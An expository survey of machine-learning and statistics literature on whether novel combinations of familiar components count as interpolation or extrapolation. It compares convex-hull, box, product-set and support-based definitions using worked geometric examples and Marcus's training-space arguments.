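# Whether novel combinations of familiar components count as interpolation or extrapolation

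## Components, combinations and two meanings of "inside the data"

A model learns from pictures of red circles, red squares and blue circles, and then has to deal with a picture of a blue square. Interpolation usually means prediction inside the data and extrapolation means prediction outside them, so the blue square's classification depends on what "inside" means. Blue things and squares both appear in the training set, but never a blue square. The picture is therefore inside the data if colour and shape only need to have appeared separately, and outside if the whole combination must have appeared. The question has no answer without a definition of the region a set of examples covers, and researchers have proposed several incompatible ones.

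Machine learning researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar components compositional generalization. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) give the example of a blue elephant riding a bicycle on the Moon, which anyone can imagine without having seen it. King and Zeng (2006) give an earlier example in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, where they ask what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 but otherwise stayed the same. Their data include Canada and various autocracies, but no autocracy that resembles Canada in other respects.

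### Factors, components and supports

A *factor* is a dimension along which inputs vary, such as colour, shape, or the height of a ball in a picture. A *component* is one value of one factor, such as red, square, or a height of 0.7. Each input combines one component from every factor.

The *training support* is the set of combinations that can occur in the training data. It is defined by the process that generates the data, so it includes combinations that could have occurred but by chance did not. The *marginal support* of a factor is the set of its values that occur in training, in any combination. The *product set* is the Cartesian product of the marginal supports, which contains every combination of their values, seen or unseen. For the coloured shapes, the training support has three members, the marginal supports are {red, blue} and {circle, square}, and the product set has four members.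 *Recombination* means handling a member of the product set that is not in the training support.

These definitions take the division into factors as given, but that division can determine whether an example contains a new component or only a new combination. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, use pictures of two balls that move in a plane, and treat the position of each ball, a pair of coordinates, as a single block. Suppose a ball appears at a spot it never occupied in training, although it has been at that height and at that horizontal position in separate pictures. Its position is a new component if each block is one factor, but a recombination of familiar components if height and horizontal position are separate factors.

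Any test that relies on averages requires numbers, so colours and shapes must first be encoded as numbers. The standard method is a *one-hot code*, a vector with one position for each possible value, a 1 in the position of the value that is present and 0 everywhere else. Red becomes (1, 0) and blue (0, 1); circle becomes (1, 0) and square (0, 1). Mahajan and colleagues join the codes of all the factors end to end, so a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0).

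A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the test cases. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, distinguish shifts in the distribution of the inputs (covariate shift), in the relation between inputs and outputs (concept shift), and in both. Mahajan and colleagues call a shift compositional if it meets two conditions. First, each combination of components yields the same distribution of images at test time as in training, so blue squares would have looked the same had some appeared in the training data. Second, the test combinations include some outside the training support but none outside the product set.

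This falls into different categories of Krueger's depending on what the model takes as input. It is a covariate shift for a model that draws a picture from a description, because only the mix of descriptions has changed. For a classifier that goes from picture to description, the relation between input and output also changes, because the description "blue square" had probability zero in training and no longer does.

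### Two ways to extend a range

Nobody disputes what interpolation and extrapolation mean when there is a single numerical factor. In an example from LibreTexts' *Extrapolation*, a page from an introductory statistics textbook, the sales data cover 10 to 40 inches of rainfall, so predicting sales for any rainfall outside that range is extrapolation. Older technical usage also involved a single variable, time. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, trace this usage to Kolmogorov and Wiener in the 1940s, for whom extrapolation meant predicting the future of a random process from its past and present, and interpolation meant estimating the process at a moment between observations.

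Add a second factor and the range has to become a region. There are two natural ways to build one.

One of them keeps the factors together. The *convex hull* of a set of points is everything that one can reach by taking weighted averages of them, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For one variable it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. For two it is a polygon with the extreme points as corners, and for three King and Zeng suggest picturing the points in shrink wrap. On the usual technical definition, interpolation is prediction inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Balestriero and colleagues define the terms this way, with the boundary counted as inside. So do Krueger and colleagues, who remark with some surprise that they could find no existing definition in the machine-learning literature. Statistics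 had one. Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model*, had already used the hull to sort new prediction points into the two classes. (An unrelated usage can confuse matters here: a model in the "interpolation regime" is one that fits its training data with zero error, wherever the test points may lie.)

The alternative is to take the factors one at a time. A point then counts as inside if its value on each factor falls within that factor's range in the training data, so the inside region is a rectangle for two factors and a box for more. This is the everyday meaning of staying within the range, and some software builds it in. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) describes a tool in the statistics package JMP that lets users slide each numerical factor between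 limits set by the range of the data. For categorical factors, the tool offers every combination of levels, which is the product set.

Ash and colleagues regard this freedom as a hazard. In their example, which uses measurements on diabetes patients, the sliders allow a high level of LDL cholesterol together with a low level of total cholesterol. Each value is in range, but no patient could have both, because total cholesterol depends on the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. The product set can therefore contain combinations that do not occur in the world, and Lachapelle and colleagues need an explicit assumption to exclude them before they can promise that recombined images will be reasonable.

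Every point in the hull is also in the box, because an average is never larger than the largest value averaged or smaller than the smallest. With one factor, every point in the box is also in the hull, but with two or more, a point can be in the box and outside the hull.

The box and the product set also differ if a factor's training values have gaps. Suppose a ball's training heights run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. A height of 0.5 is within the range but not in the marginal support. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) reserves "interpolation" for cases where the missing values lie in the middle of a factor's domain, and "extrapolation" for cases where they lie towards either end. It calls a new combination of components that were all present in training a compositional problem. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) call much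 the same thing "Cartesian-product extrapolation", though the two papers do not disagree about the facts.

### Three layouts

Three small arrangements of training data are enough to bring out most of the differences between these definitions.

The *corner layout* is the table of coloured shapes, with three cells seen and one missing.

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen: (1, 0, 1, 0) | seen: (1, 0, 0, 1) |
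| **blue** | seen: (0, 1, 1, 0) | missing: (0, 1, 0, 1) |

Mahajan and colleagues use a photographic version of it, the Waterbirds dataset, which shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Their training data contain waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds, while waterbirds on land appear only in the test data. In the better-known use of the dataset, all four groups occur in training but some are rare, so the problem is imbalance and no recombination is needed.

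The *cross layout* has two numerical factors, each running from 0 to 1. In training, each factor varies over its full range while the other stays at a base value. With both base values at 0.5, the training points form a plus sign inside the unit square; with both at 0, they lie along the bottom and left edges. Each marginal support is the full interval, so the product set is the full square. Nearly all of it is unseen, because the training points form two line segments, which cover no area. Wiedemer and colleagues use a richer version with pictures of two sprites (small simple figures). In each training picture, at least one sprite has its base form, such as an orange triangle, while the other may vary in position, shape, size and colour. The test draws on all pairs of sprite forms.

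The *L layout* is the unit square without its upper right quarter. It comes from Lachapelle and colleagues, who generate pictures of two balls that move only up and down, with the balls' heights as the two factors. Each ball visits every height, but no training picture has both balls in the upper half, so the training support covers three quarters of the product set. The cross contains no example in which both factors depart from their base values, so it provides no direct evidence of an *interaction*, an effect of two components together that is not the sum of their separate effects. The L has many examples in which both heights vary, and lacks them only in the quarter used for testing.

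### What a case is called and whether its output can be known

Whether the missing quarter of the L counts as inside or outside the data depends only on where its points lie relative to the data points, so it can be decided without looking at any outputs. Knowing those positions is not enough to tell whether the data fix the outputs in that quarter.

Suppose a rule assigns a number to each coloured shape: 2 to the red circle, 5 to the red square and 3 to the blue circle. If any rule is possible, the number for the blue square can be anything. But if the number must be the sum of a term for the colour and a term for the shape, then changing a circle to a square always adds 3, so the blue square must get 6. The two cases differ only in which rules are possible, since the examples and the blue square's position relative to them are the same.

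An unseen output is *determined*, relative to a stated class of functions, if all the functions in the class that fit the training support agree on it. This is a fairly weak property. The determined output can be wrong if the true rule is outside the class, as 6 is if the rule includes a bonus for blue squares. A trained network may also fail to produce the determined output, since it may learn a function outside the class. Still, without determination a correct answer is partly luck. Lachapelle and colleagues make this point about models that generate images. Even a model that has correctly separated the two balls in the training pictures may differ from the true picture-producing function elsewhere, unless both functions are restricted in some way.

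Interpolation can face this difficulty too. King and Zeng observe that, special cases aside, we can't learn anything about points other than the data points themselves without assumptions about the true function. This applies inside the hull as much as outside. If the data consist of one observation at 0 and one at 1, and any function is possible, then the value at 0.5 is as undetermined as the value at 5.

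What people usually have in mind is some assumption of smoothness, and such an assumption narrows the possible outputs without fixing them. King and Zeng work out one version. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same prediction at a point x* in the centre of the data, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At any other point x their predictions can then differ by at most about

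(L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to x*).

So the possible disagreement grows with distance from the data. They care about the hull for this reason, since points outside it generally lie farther from the data. They concede that the link is loose, because if most of the data sit near the edge of the hull, a point in the empty middle is inside the hull but far from nearly all the data.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) defines extrapolation as inference outside the support of the input variables, where the function of interest exists but the data may not identify it. It assumes that the function behaves no more extremely outside the support than on it, and derives lower and upper bounds for the function's values. These bounds coincide on the support but may differ outside it. King and Zeng mention a similar definition from Manski but set it aside, partly because the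 support is hard to estimate from a sample with more than a few variables.

The support-based definition has a different drawback for recombination. A recombined case lies outside the training support by definition, so all recombination counts as extrapolation, and the blue square is in the same class as a purple hexagon. Yet the rule that adds a colour term to a shape term predicts 6 for the blue square but does not determine a value for the purple hexagon, because no training example contains purple or a hexagon.

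## The convex-hull test and why it often says extrapolation

The case for calling recombination extrapolation is a short argument:

1. Extrapolation is prediction outside the convex hull of the training points.
2. A combination that never occurred in training lies outside that hull.
3. Therefore recombination is extrapolation.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) also defines extrapolation as prediction outside the hull. Because this is a definition, one can prefer another but not refute it. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) prefers the box, on the grounds that a model that extrapolates successfully outside the box would also do so under the hull definition. This doesn't follow. The hull definition also counts points inside the box but outside the hull, such as the blue square, and a model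 could do well outside the box and still fail on them.

The claim that unseen combinations lie outside the convex hull is geometric, so we can test it on the three layouts. It always holds for one-hot codes but fails in many numerical cases.

### Categorical factors

With m factors, every one-hot code contains m ones. The inner product of two codes is the number of positions where both have a one, which is the number of factors on which the two inputs agree. A code's inner product with itself is therefore m. Its inner product with the code of any other combination is at most m − 1, because the two combinations differ on at least one factor.

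The code of an unseen combination has an inner product of at most m − 1 with each training code. Its inner product with a weighted average of training codes is the weighted average of those values, so it is also at most m − 1. The unseen code's inner product with itself is m, so no weighted average of training codes can equal it, and it lies outside the hull.

In the corner layout, m is 2. The blue square, (0, 1, 0, 1), has inner product 0 with the red circle, 1 with both the red square and the blue circle, and 2 with itself. Any weighted average of the other three points has an inner product of at most 1 with the blue square, so the blue square lies outside their convex hull.

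The proof doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Ten factors with ten values each give ten billion combinations, and even if a model has seen all but one, the last is still outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues use a related fact when they take the corners of a hypercube as a dataset in which every point is extrapolation from all the others.

Apart from the training points, the hull contains only mixtures of them. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of a person who is 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer, and suggests that when everyone in the data has one occupation, it may be more sensible to consider only the points of the hull that have one occupation. But if every factor is categorical, the proof shows that this restriction leaves only the combinations already seen, so the hull test just checks whether the exact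 combination occurred in training.

Adding a numerical factor makes the test count only slightly more cases as interpolation. Someone coded as 100% programmer can only be an average of programmers in the data. So if the oldest programmer in the data is 50, a 60-year-old programmer is outside the hull, no matter how many 60-year-old nurses the data includes.

### Numerical factors

In the L layout, every training picture has at least one ball at a height of 0.5 or less, so the two heights add up to at most 1.5. The same is true of any average of training pictures. The hull therefore stops at the line from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1), a diagonal of the missing quarter, and includes the half of that quarter below the line. For instance, the point (0.7, 0.7) is inside the hull because it is midway between (0.95, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.95), both in the training support. The point (0.8, 0.8) is outside, since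 its heights add up to 1.6.

This line seems to have little to do with the pictures. Both points represent pictures with two balls in the upper half, which no training picture has, but one counts as interpolation and the other as extrapolation. Statisticians do not always draw the line there when data are laid out this way. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) simulates 1,000 observations, none of them in the quadrant where both predictors are positive, and fits a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). In the empty quadrant, the forest's predictions rise roughly with the square of the first predictor, and the paper treats them all as extrapolation, whichever half of the quadrant they are in. A test by Hooker, which *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) describes, also treats the two halves alike. It compares how likely a point is under the data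 distribution and under a uniform distribution, and the extrapolation risk is at its maximum where there are no data.

The cross layout gives a different result, which gets more extreme as factors are added. With all base values at 0, the training points lie on the d edges of the unit cube that meet at the origin. Their hull consists of all points with non-negative coordinates that add up to at most 1. (To reach such a point, give the far end of each edge a weight equal to the matching coordinate and leave the remaining weight on the origin.) Call the volume of this region V_d. A slice through it at height h on the last factor is the same region with one factor fewer, shrunk by 1 − h in every direction. So

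V_d = V_{d−1} × ∫₀¹ (1 − h)^{d−1} dh = V_{d−1} / d,

and since V₁ = 1, the hull fills 1/d! of the product set. With the base values at 0.5 the answer is the same. The hull then consists of 2^d pieces, one for each choice of up or down on every factor, and each piece is a half-size copy with volume (1/2)^d / d!.

Suppose the L is extended to d balls, so that the training data lack only the pictures with all d in the upper half. The heights in any training picture then add up to at most d − 0.5, and the hull is the part of the cube where this holds. The hull leaves out a corner of volume (1/2)^d / d!, while the missing region has volume (1/2)^d, so this time 1/d! is the share of unseen combinations *outside* the hull.

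| Number of factors | Cross: share of unseen combinations inside the hull | L: share of unseen combinations inside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9999997 |

It seems right that the test gives different results for the cross and the L with ten balls, because the cross never has two factors away from their base values together, whereas the L has up to nine high at once. But the claim that unseen combinations lie outside the hull is false for half of them in the two-factor layouts and for nearly all of them in the ten-factor L.

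### How the coding changes the verdict

Suppose a table has three values on each of two factors, and every cell except the centre occurs in training. If the values are coded as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the centre is (2, 2), the average of (1, 1) and (3, 3), so it is inside the hull. With one-hot codes it is outside, by the proof above.

Numerical coding is arguably natural for sizes or temperatures, but the numbering of colours is arbitrary, which makes the test's result arbitrary too. Suppose the missing cell is at a corner of the table, such as (3, 3). It is outside the hull because the coordinates of every other cell add up to at most 5. If we renumber the colours so that the missing cell's colour is 2, the same cell is inside the hull.

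Some changes of coding make no difference. Shifting, stretching or rotating the data preserves weighted averages, so it doesn't matter whether heights are in inches or centimetres. Coding categories with fewer numbers than one-hot doesn't matter either. Rauch, in *Methods for Multiple Linear Regression Analysis*, codes brown, blue and green eyes as (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These three points don't lie on a line, so none of them is an average of the others, and the missing centre stays outside the hull.

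A nonlinear rescaling of one factor can change the result. In the cross layout with base values at 0, the point (0.6, 0.6) is outside the hull because its coordinates add up to 1.2. Suppose the first factor is an object's speed, as a fraction of the maximum, and someone records kinetic energy instead. Energy grows with the square of speed, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 while the training values still run from 0 to 1. The coordinates now add up to 0.96, so the point is inside the hull, even though the object and its motion haven't changed.

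Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, gives an example in the opposite direction. Two neurons respond to positions along a line, each most strongly near its own preferred position. The training points are two positions on the line, and the test points are all the positions between them, so every test point is inside the hull. But the line becomes a curve when each position is plotted by the activity of the two neurons, and every test point then falls outside the hull, which is the straight segment between the training points.

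### Hidden extrapolation

A point can fall outside the joint range of the training data even when each variable is within its own range. Rauch, following a 1992 regression textbook by Montgomery and Peck, calls this hidden extrapolation. The usual precaution of comparing each new value with a histogram of that variable's training values can't reveal it, because the histograms don't show which values occurred together.

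As a further check Rauch recommends the *leverage* of the new point,

h₀ = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵀ,

where X is a matrix with one row for each training case and x is the row for the new case, both with a leading 1 for the intercept. If h₀ is larger than the largest leverage among the training cases, the prediction is probably an extrapolation. Ash and colleagues explain leverage as a distance from the centre of the data that takes the correlations between variables into account. In their diabetes example, the settings that maximize the predicted response have a leverage of 8.62, and no training patient exceeds 0.18.

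The check also flags the blue square. If colour and shape are each coded 0 or 1, all three training cases have leverage 1 and the blue square has leverage 3.

Leverage isn't a full substitute for the hull, though. Its largest value on the hull always occurs at a training point, so a new point with higher leverage than every training point must be outside. But a point can be outside the hull without having higher leverage than every training point. With data spread evenly over the L, the point (0.8, 0.8) is outside the hull but has lower leverage than the training point at (0, 0). This is because (0, 0) is far from the centre of the data, even though most of the data lies toward the lower left.

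For models other than linear regression, Ash and colleagues use a related distance, Hotelling's T², and shrink the estimated correlations towards zero when data are scarce. This makes their test less likely to flag an unusual combination in small samples, which they consider sensible because correlations there can arise by chance. The same caution makes sense for recombination. If a sample of a dozen shapes contains no blue square, that may be an accident, but in a sample of a million it probably isn't.

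### The objection from high dimension

Even when unseen combinations lie outside the hull, the label "extrapolation" may not distinguish them from ordinary test cases. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the training set, even when it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. They also drew data from a single curve that winds through d dimensions, and the number of samples needed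 for new points to fall in the hull still grew exponentially with d. Krueger and colleagues use a circle to explain how this can happen, since no point on a circle is in the hull of other points on it.

Results for real images are similar. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) lies outside the hull of its training set. For CIFAR-10, this was also true in a 64-dimensional layer of a trained network. When Balestriero and colleagues picked 10 random coordinates from a 512-dimensional layer of a pretrained network, 92% of the CIFAR test images were inside the hull. With 30 coordinates, none were.

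One can make the same point about recombination without statistics. In pictures of pure red and pure blue shapes on black, each pixel is either fully on or fully off in each colour channel. Every such picture is therefore a corner of a hypercube and lies outside the hull of any collection of other such pictures. This is true of the blue square, and also of a red circle one pixel to the left of every red circle in the training set. Being outside the hull is therefore no more reason to expect failure on the blue square than on the shifted red circle.

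A defender of the argument can answer that the hull should be computed in the space of factors, which has few dimensions. With one-hot codes for colour and shape, the shifted red circle has the same code as any other red circle, so it is inside the hull and only the blue square is outside. This does single out recombination, but in that space calling the blue square "outside" only means that the combination is unseen, so it gives no further reason to expect failure.

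### Repairs

Bonnasse-Gahot makes a related reply about trained networks. On the 128-unit last hidden layer of several image classifiers, he trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs it. A bottleneck of eight dimensions, or even four, preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and the great majority of test images fell inside the hull in that compressed space. Yousefzadeh had found no sign of such a space in the layer he examined. The two findings are compatible because the autoencoder transforms the layer nonlinearly, and this can change which points are in the hull.

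This probably does not help with unseen combinations. The images came from the standard test sets, which do not hold out combinations of factors. Even if an autoencoder recovered exactly two coordinates, one for colour and one for shape, the blue square would be the fourth corner of a rectangle, outside the triangle formed by the other three.

Other repairs keep the hull but measure how far outside it a point lies. Yousefzadeh found that the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units from the hull, whose two most distant points are 13,621 units apart. He calls this extrapolation "to a moderate degree". Distance separates some cases that the yes-or-no test treats the same. In the corner layout with one-hot codes, the blue square is at distance 1 from the hull. A purple hexagon, whose color and shape are both new, is at distance √3, or about 1.73, when the code has an extra position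 for each. With ten two-valued factors and 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations seen, the missing one is only about 0.45 from the hull.

*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) also replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded score, because a prediction just outside the hull may still be trustworthy. The paper computes this score from the features a network has learned, because nonlinear features can behave arbitrarily between data points, even with only one input variable. A recombined case can therefore be near the data for one network and far from them for another.

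Optimization researchers use the hull to keep a search close to the data. They fit a model to data and then search for the input with the best predicted outcome, but the search tends to end up far from the data, where the model is wrong. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, compare ways to restrict the search, including the box, the hull and a hull enlarged by a margin the user chooses. Maragno and colleagues had proposed the margin because the plain hull may be too conservative in high dimensions. The margin would have to be 1 to include the blue square, which is half the greatest distance between two training points.

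Zhu and Burer propose attaching the outputs to the inputs and taking the convex hull of the pairs. On problems where they knew the true function, this generally gave smaller prediction errors at the chosen solution than the alternatives. Recombined cases outside the ordinary hull are still excluded, since a pair can only be in the new hull if its input is in the ordinary one. The new hull can also exclude correct predictions. Suppose the output in the L layout is the product of the two heights, so the correct output at (0.7, 0.7) is 0.49. On the training support, the product is never more than a third of the sum of the heights. Any weighted average of training examples whose inputs average to (0.7, 0.7) therefore has an output of at most 0.467, which leaves the correct pair outside the hull.

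With few numerical variables, the plain hull is still a useful warning. King and Zeng's version of the test needs only a quick linear program, and it catches hidden extrapolation that checking each variable's range separately misses. Linear prediction also changes at the boundary. With two observations on a line, a prediction between them is a weighted average of the observed outputs, while a prediction beyond them needs a negative weight, as *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points* (2017) notes. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), predictions are less reliable outside the hull in most practical cases, but a point just outside and close to the data can be easier to predict than one inside in a sparse region. The part of the L's empty quarter that lies inside the hull is such a region.

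## The product of component ranges and why it says familiar

There is also an argument that recombination is interpolation:

1. A test case is inside the data if each of its components occurred in training.
2. In recombination, each component occurred in training.
3. Therefore recombination is inside the data.

The second premise is true by the definition of recombination, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first. The region the first premise describes is the product set of the component ranges. It contains both (0.7, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.8) from the L example, although only one of them is inside the hull.

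A few training examples can produce a very large product set. Suppose there are ten factors with ten values each, and ten training examples. The first example has the first value of every factor, the second has the second value of every factor, and so on. Every value occurs in training, so all ten billion combinations are inside the product set. In the hull test with one-hot codes, by contrast, the one missing combination was outside the hull even when all the others were in the training data.

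### Formal versions

Wiedemer and colleagues define the idea as a relation between two distributions. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution over inputs with K factors, and write P_k and Q_k for the distributions of factor k alone. P has *compositional support* with respect to Q if

supp P_k = supp Q_k for every k from 1 to K,

where "supp" stands for the support, so each factor has the same marginal support in training and in testing.

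Taken literally, the equals sign is too strict. If the test set for the corner layout contains only blue squares, its marginal supports are {blue} and {square}, which are smaller than the training supports, so the condition fails. But Wiedemer and colleagues explain the condition as requiring that the test distribution contain only components present in training, which is true whenever each test support lies within the corresponding training support. The difference doesn't affect their experiment, which tests on all pairs of sprites.

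Lachapelle and colleagues start from a set of training points Z and a partition B of the coordinates into blocks. For each block b, let Z_b be its marginal support. The *Cartesian-product extension* of Z is then the product set:

CPE_B(Z) = ∏ Z_b, with one term for each block b in B.

The result depends on the partition as well as the data. Suppose the training set consists of a small red circle and a large blue square. If size, colour and shape are three separate blocks, the extension has eight members. If colour and shape form a single block, that block has only the values "red circle" and "blue square", so the extension has four members. If all three form one block, the extension contains only the two training examples.

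For language, Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, use a version that also treats rules as components. In their example, a model can learn the parts of the command "jump twice and turn left" from "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left". They require every primitive and rule in the test to appear in training, but no combination of primitives and rule to appear in both.

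### Marcus's training space

Recombination does count as interpolation in an older version from cognitive science. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) asked whether the neural networks psychologists then used could explain how people extend a rule to new items. For example, most people complete "a blicket is a ..." with "blicket", even if they have never seen the word before.

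Marcus describes each input by n binary features, each with two possible feature values. An input that is not in the training set lies within the *training space* if all its feature values appeared in the training set, and outside it otherwise. Informally, he says, one can think of generalization within the training space as interpolation and generalization outside it as extrapolation.

One of his examples has two training inputs, [101] and [011]. The input [111] is within the training space because each feature had the value 1 in at least one training input. As he notes, [111] is not a linear combination of the two training inputs. It is therefore outside their convex hull, so the two tests give different results.

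Marcus's later definitions are looser. In *Relations between Variables* (2003), he describes the training space as the area of the input space where the training set is clustered. This leaves unclear whether a missing corner belongs to a cluster, but his examples fit the earlier definition. If all the training inputs are even numbers in binary, all even numbers are inside the training space and all odd numbers are outside it, because odd numbers end in 1 and no training input does.

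In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) refers to the training distribution instead. In his example, a network learns to copy its input from the strings 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. He counts 1110, 1100 and 0110 as "within the training distribution", and strings that end in 1 as outside it. The only training string whose second digit is 1 is 0100, where every other digit is 0. 1110, 1100 and 0110 all combine that 1 with another 1, so they are recombinations. If the training process can produce only the four training strings, these three are outside the training support, and "within the distribution" can only mean within the product set.

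### Different names for the same situation

Other papers call recombination extrapolation. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies models that draw pictures from descriptions. It refers to the "extrapolation challenge" of drawing a peacock eating rice when the training pictures show peacocks and rice only separately. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of reasoning steps and describes compositional generalization as an extrapolation problem. According to Wiedemer and colleagues, Netanyahu and colleagues study predictions outside the training support in general, and touch on recombination only as a workaround for extrapolation.

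| Work | What it calls recombination | What "inside" or "outside" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 1998 | informally, interpolation | the product set |
| Marcus, 2020 | generalization within the training distribution | in effect, the product set |
| Wiedemer and colleagues | a compositional problem, neither interpolation nor extrapolation | each factor's marginal support: a gap in the middle means interpolation, a gap at an end means extrapolation |
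| Lachapelle and colleagues | Cartesian-product extrapolation | the training support |
| Kong and colleagues, 2025 | compositional generalization, with an "extrapolation challenge" | the training support |
| Kong and colleagues, 2026 | compositional generalization, an extrapolation problem | the training support |
| Fu and Liu | recombination rather than extrapolation, but also a source of extrapolation | the components in one passage, the data distribution in another |

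Fu and Liu say in their introduction that recombination enables extrapolation beyond the data distribution, but in their problem definition they contrast recombination with extrapolation to unseen components. The two passages are consistent if the first refers to whole combinations outside the data and the second to components outside it.

Most of the disagreement in the table is of this kind. Nobody in it denies that the blue square is a new combination of familiar components. Marcus's label matters more, though, because he also claims that a large class of networks can't generalize certain rules outside the training space. If he is right, the boundary of the product set matters to what networks can do, which is a better reason than convenience to draw the line there.

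### Does it matter that the components are familiar?

Marcus's claim rests on how backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights. For a weight that leads out of an input unit,

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the input unit.

Suppose each colour and each shape has its own input unit. If no training picture contains purple, the purple unit's activation is always 0 during training, so its weights never change from their random starting values. The blue and square units have both been active, so training has adjusted their weights. This gives some support to counting a case with only familiar components as inside the data.

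Marcus's simulations fit this account. He trained networks to copy ten-digit binary strings but showed them only even numbers. Given odd numbers, the networks put a 0 in the last place, whatever learning rate or number of hidden units he chose. As an example of recombination, he describes Hinton's 1986 family-tree network, which learned facts such as Penny being the mother of Arthur and Victoria. Hinton trained it on 100 of 104 facts, and it got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. Marcus observes that Hinton tested only people who already appeared in many training facts. The components were therefore familiar, though four test facts are not much evidence.

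Another of Marcus's experiments, from 2003, counts against the product set. The network receives four digits and a fifth input that tells it whether to copy the digits or invert them (turn each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0). He trained it to invert all 16 strings, and then to copy only the strings whose fourth digit is 0. For the fourth digit of the output, this is the corner layout again:

| | fourth digit is 0 | fourth digit is 1 |
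|---|---|---|
| **invert** | seen: output 1 | seen: output 0 |
| **copy** | seen: output 0 | missing: correct output 1 |

The network failed to copy 1111. Every input unit had been both on and off during training, so the test case is within the training space as Marcus defined it in 1998. But changing the instruction reverses the effect of the fourth digit, and the network had no examples of that effect under "copy".

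Marcus deals with such cases by defining the training space relative to a particular function. In the 1998 article, he trained a network to copy all ten-digit strings and then to reverse the order of the digits in even numbers only. It did not learn to reverse odd numbers. He concludes that a 1 in the last place is inside the training space for copying but outside it for reversal. This is reasonable when the two functions are separate tasks, but in the copy-or-invert network the choice of function is itself an input. To count the failed case as outside the training space, Marcus has to require that "copy" and "fourth digit is 1" have occurred together in training. This gives up the first premise of the argument, since familiar components are no longer enough to put a case inside the space.

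He had already conceded that networks sometimes fail within the training space. He cites the parity problem, in which the network has to determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Each digit can be familiar, but no digit helps predict the answer without the others.

Networks can also succeed outside the training space. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) accepts Marcus's explanation for standard networks but shows that convolutional networks can avoid the limitation he describes. These networks share weights between seen and unseen features, so training on one feature also adjusts the weights for another that has never been active. The choice of which weights to share was based on each task's symmetries, so some of the knowledge came from the design rather than the examples.

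Changing how the inputs are coded can also help. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), the task is to recognize whether two symbols are identical, including symbols such as Y and Z that never appear in training. A broad class of learning methods can't do this with one-hot codes, but they can do it in part with a distributed code, in which several units together represent each letter. But a distributed code may also turn a new letter into a new combination of familiar unit values, which would put it inside the training space. So this result shows that whether a letter counts as inside the training space depends on the coding, as much as it shows success outside that space.

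### Which factors?

The copy-or-invert network takes its factors from its input units. For pictures, this choice makes the test useless. The pictures that Lachapelle and colleagues use are 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 12,288 numbers. Suppose each number has 256 possible levels, and a model trains on 256 blank frames, one for each shade from black to white. Each number has then taken every possible value. If these numbers are the factors, the product set contains every picture that fits in the frame, including random noise and photographs. By this test, every picture would be familiar to a model that has only seen blank frames.

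At the other extreme, one can treat the whole picture as a single factor. The product set is then the training support, so no recombination is possible. One can therefore get the verdict one wants on a picture by choosing between these two extremes.

There are also choices in between. Marcus discusses a model of reading by Seidenberg and McClelland that represents a word by its groups of three successive sounds. A new word that contains a group absent from the training words is outside the training space, even if all its individual sounds are familiar. In other models, which have separate units for each syllable, a word with more syllables than any training word is also outside the space.

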